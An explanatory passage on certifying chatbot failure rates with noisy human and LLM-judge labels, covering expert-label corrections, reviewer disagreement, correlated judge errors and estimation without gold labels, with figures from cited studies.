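Human reviewers can be unreliable, even after screening. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) rechecked 108 of the errors that crowdworkers had marked in computer-generated texts and judged only 45.3% of these marks correct, although the workers had passed a qualification test. The language models it tested had a similar rate.

For some questions a better label exists but costs more. If the chatbot calls a mole harmless, a biopsy can settle whether it was right. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, use a few expensive labels to correct the ordinary human ones, and the corrected human labels to correct the proxy. Ordinary reviewers label each case with probability π, and an expert then rules on a reviewed case with probability ρ. Each case contributes the sum of three terms:

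- the loss predicted from the proxy;
- if reviewers labelled the case, (loss predicted from their labels − loss predicted from the proxy)/π;
- if an expert ruled on it, (loss from the expert's label − loss predicted from the reviewers' labels)/(πρ).

The predictions cancel on average, as in the simpler correction, leaving the expert's verdict. The expert also has to see some cases where the reviewers agree, because their shared answer can be wrong.

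Chew and Williams simulated 50,000 cases in which two reviewers found the same items hard. When they treated the reviewers' combined vote as the truth, nominal 95% intervals for the average contained the true value in only 43% to 82% of runs, depending on how reliable the reviewers were. The two-stage correction raised that share to about 94% or 95%. It also reduced the typical error by 19% with good reviewers and by about 1% with poor ones, compared with using the expert labels alone.

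### When people disagree about what counts as a failure

Reviewers may disagree about whether an answer about fasting is harmful because they weigh the reader's freedom and safety differently. No test can settle the question, and hiring better reviewers will not remove such differences. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) argues that many items have no single correct rating. In its experiments, standard ways of choosing an LLM judge, which reduce several human ratings to one, picked judges that performed up to 34% worse than those chosen by other methods.

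The choice of reviewers can matter more than the choice of judge. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one language model's ratings of 1,600 news summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. Averaged over four qualities such as coherence and relevance, the correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. The judge's label multiplier is therefore 1.4 with the experts and 1.0 with the crowdworkers. Increasing the judge's size 64-fold raised its correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but hardly changed its correlation with the crowdworkers.

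Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. But their ratings depended on which article was summarized, not on which system wrote the summary. High agreement among reviewers therefore does not show that they are measuring what the user wants to control. The comparison with the experts has a weakness, because the experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second. Even so, the two panels clearly did not measure the same thing.

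When reviewers disagree, the guarantee applies to a particular labelling procedure, including the reviewers, their instructions and how their votes are combined. Changing the procedure can change the result. If one in ten reviewers objects to each answer, the failure rate is 0% by majority vote but 10% if the loss is the share of reviewers who object. The chatbot then meets an 8% target only under the first definition. Collecting more proxy labels cannot show which definition to use, so the user has to choose one before calibration and state it in the certificate.

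### When nobody can check the output

For some outputs, such as a summary of 100,000 pages or medical advice whose effects appear after 20 years, no available person can supply a better label at any price. Reviewers can report only whether they noticed a fault, so the guarantee limits only the rate of noticed faults.

How an answer looks affects what reviewers notice. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, and tended to treat many references as a sign of quality, whether or not the sources were credible. A judge may have the same biases, and the scores of the judge that Narayanan tested varied with the length of the summary. If the judge and reviewers overlook the same three in ten failures, they agree on every case. The correction is then zero, the estimated label savings are large, and a chatbot that fails 10%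 of the time again appears to fail 7% of the time.

Adding judges helps only as far as their errors differ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which makes the ten worth about 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5 independent ones. By the same formula, any number of such judges would be worth fewer than five. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two judges marked answers to riddles from many cultures. Human annotators disagreed on 27% of the answers on which the judges disagreed, and on about 3% of the others, so disagreement between judges is a good guide to which cases need an expert. But the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, which their disagreements can't reveal.

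*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) shows that three or more imperfect judges can replace trusted labels if their errors meet a strong assumption. Three yes-or-no judges produce eight patterns of verdicts, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the failure rate and two error rates per judge. The method assumes that the judges err independently among cases with the same true label and visible features. Features such as a numerical summary of the text can account for some of the difficulty the judges share, and with more than three judges the user can partly test the assumption. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) uses several fallible human labels per item in a similar way. If all the judges or human labelers respond to plausibility instead of truth, though,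 both methods will estimate how often answers look implausible.

A user who can limit E[L − H], the gap between the true risk and the human-labelled risk, using evidence from outside the calibration data can still make a claim about the true risk. If reviewers overlook failures on at most 2% of all answers, certifying the human-labelled risk at 6% supports a claim that the true risk is at most 8%. The user could estimate the share of overlooked failures by planting known faults among the answers and counting how many the reviewers find, but this tests reviewers only on the kinds of fault that someone knew how to plant.
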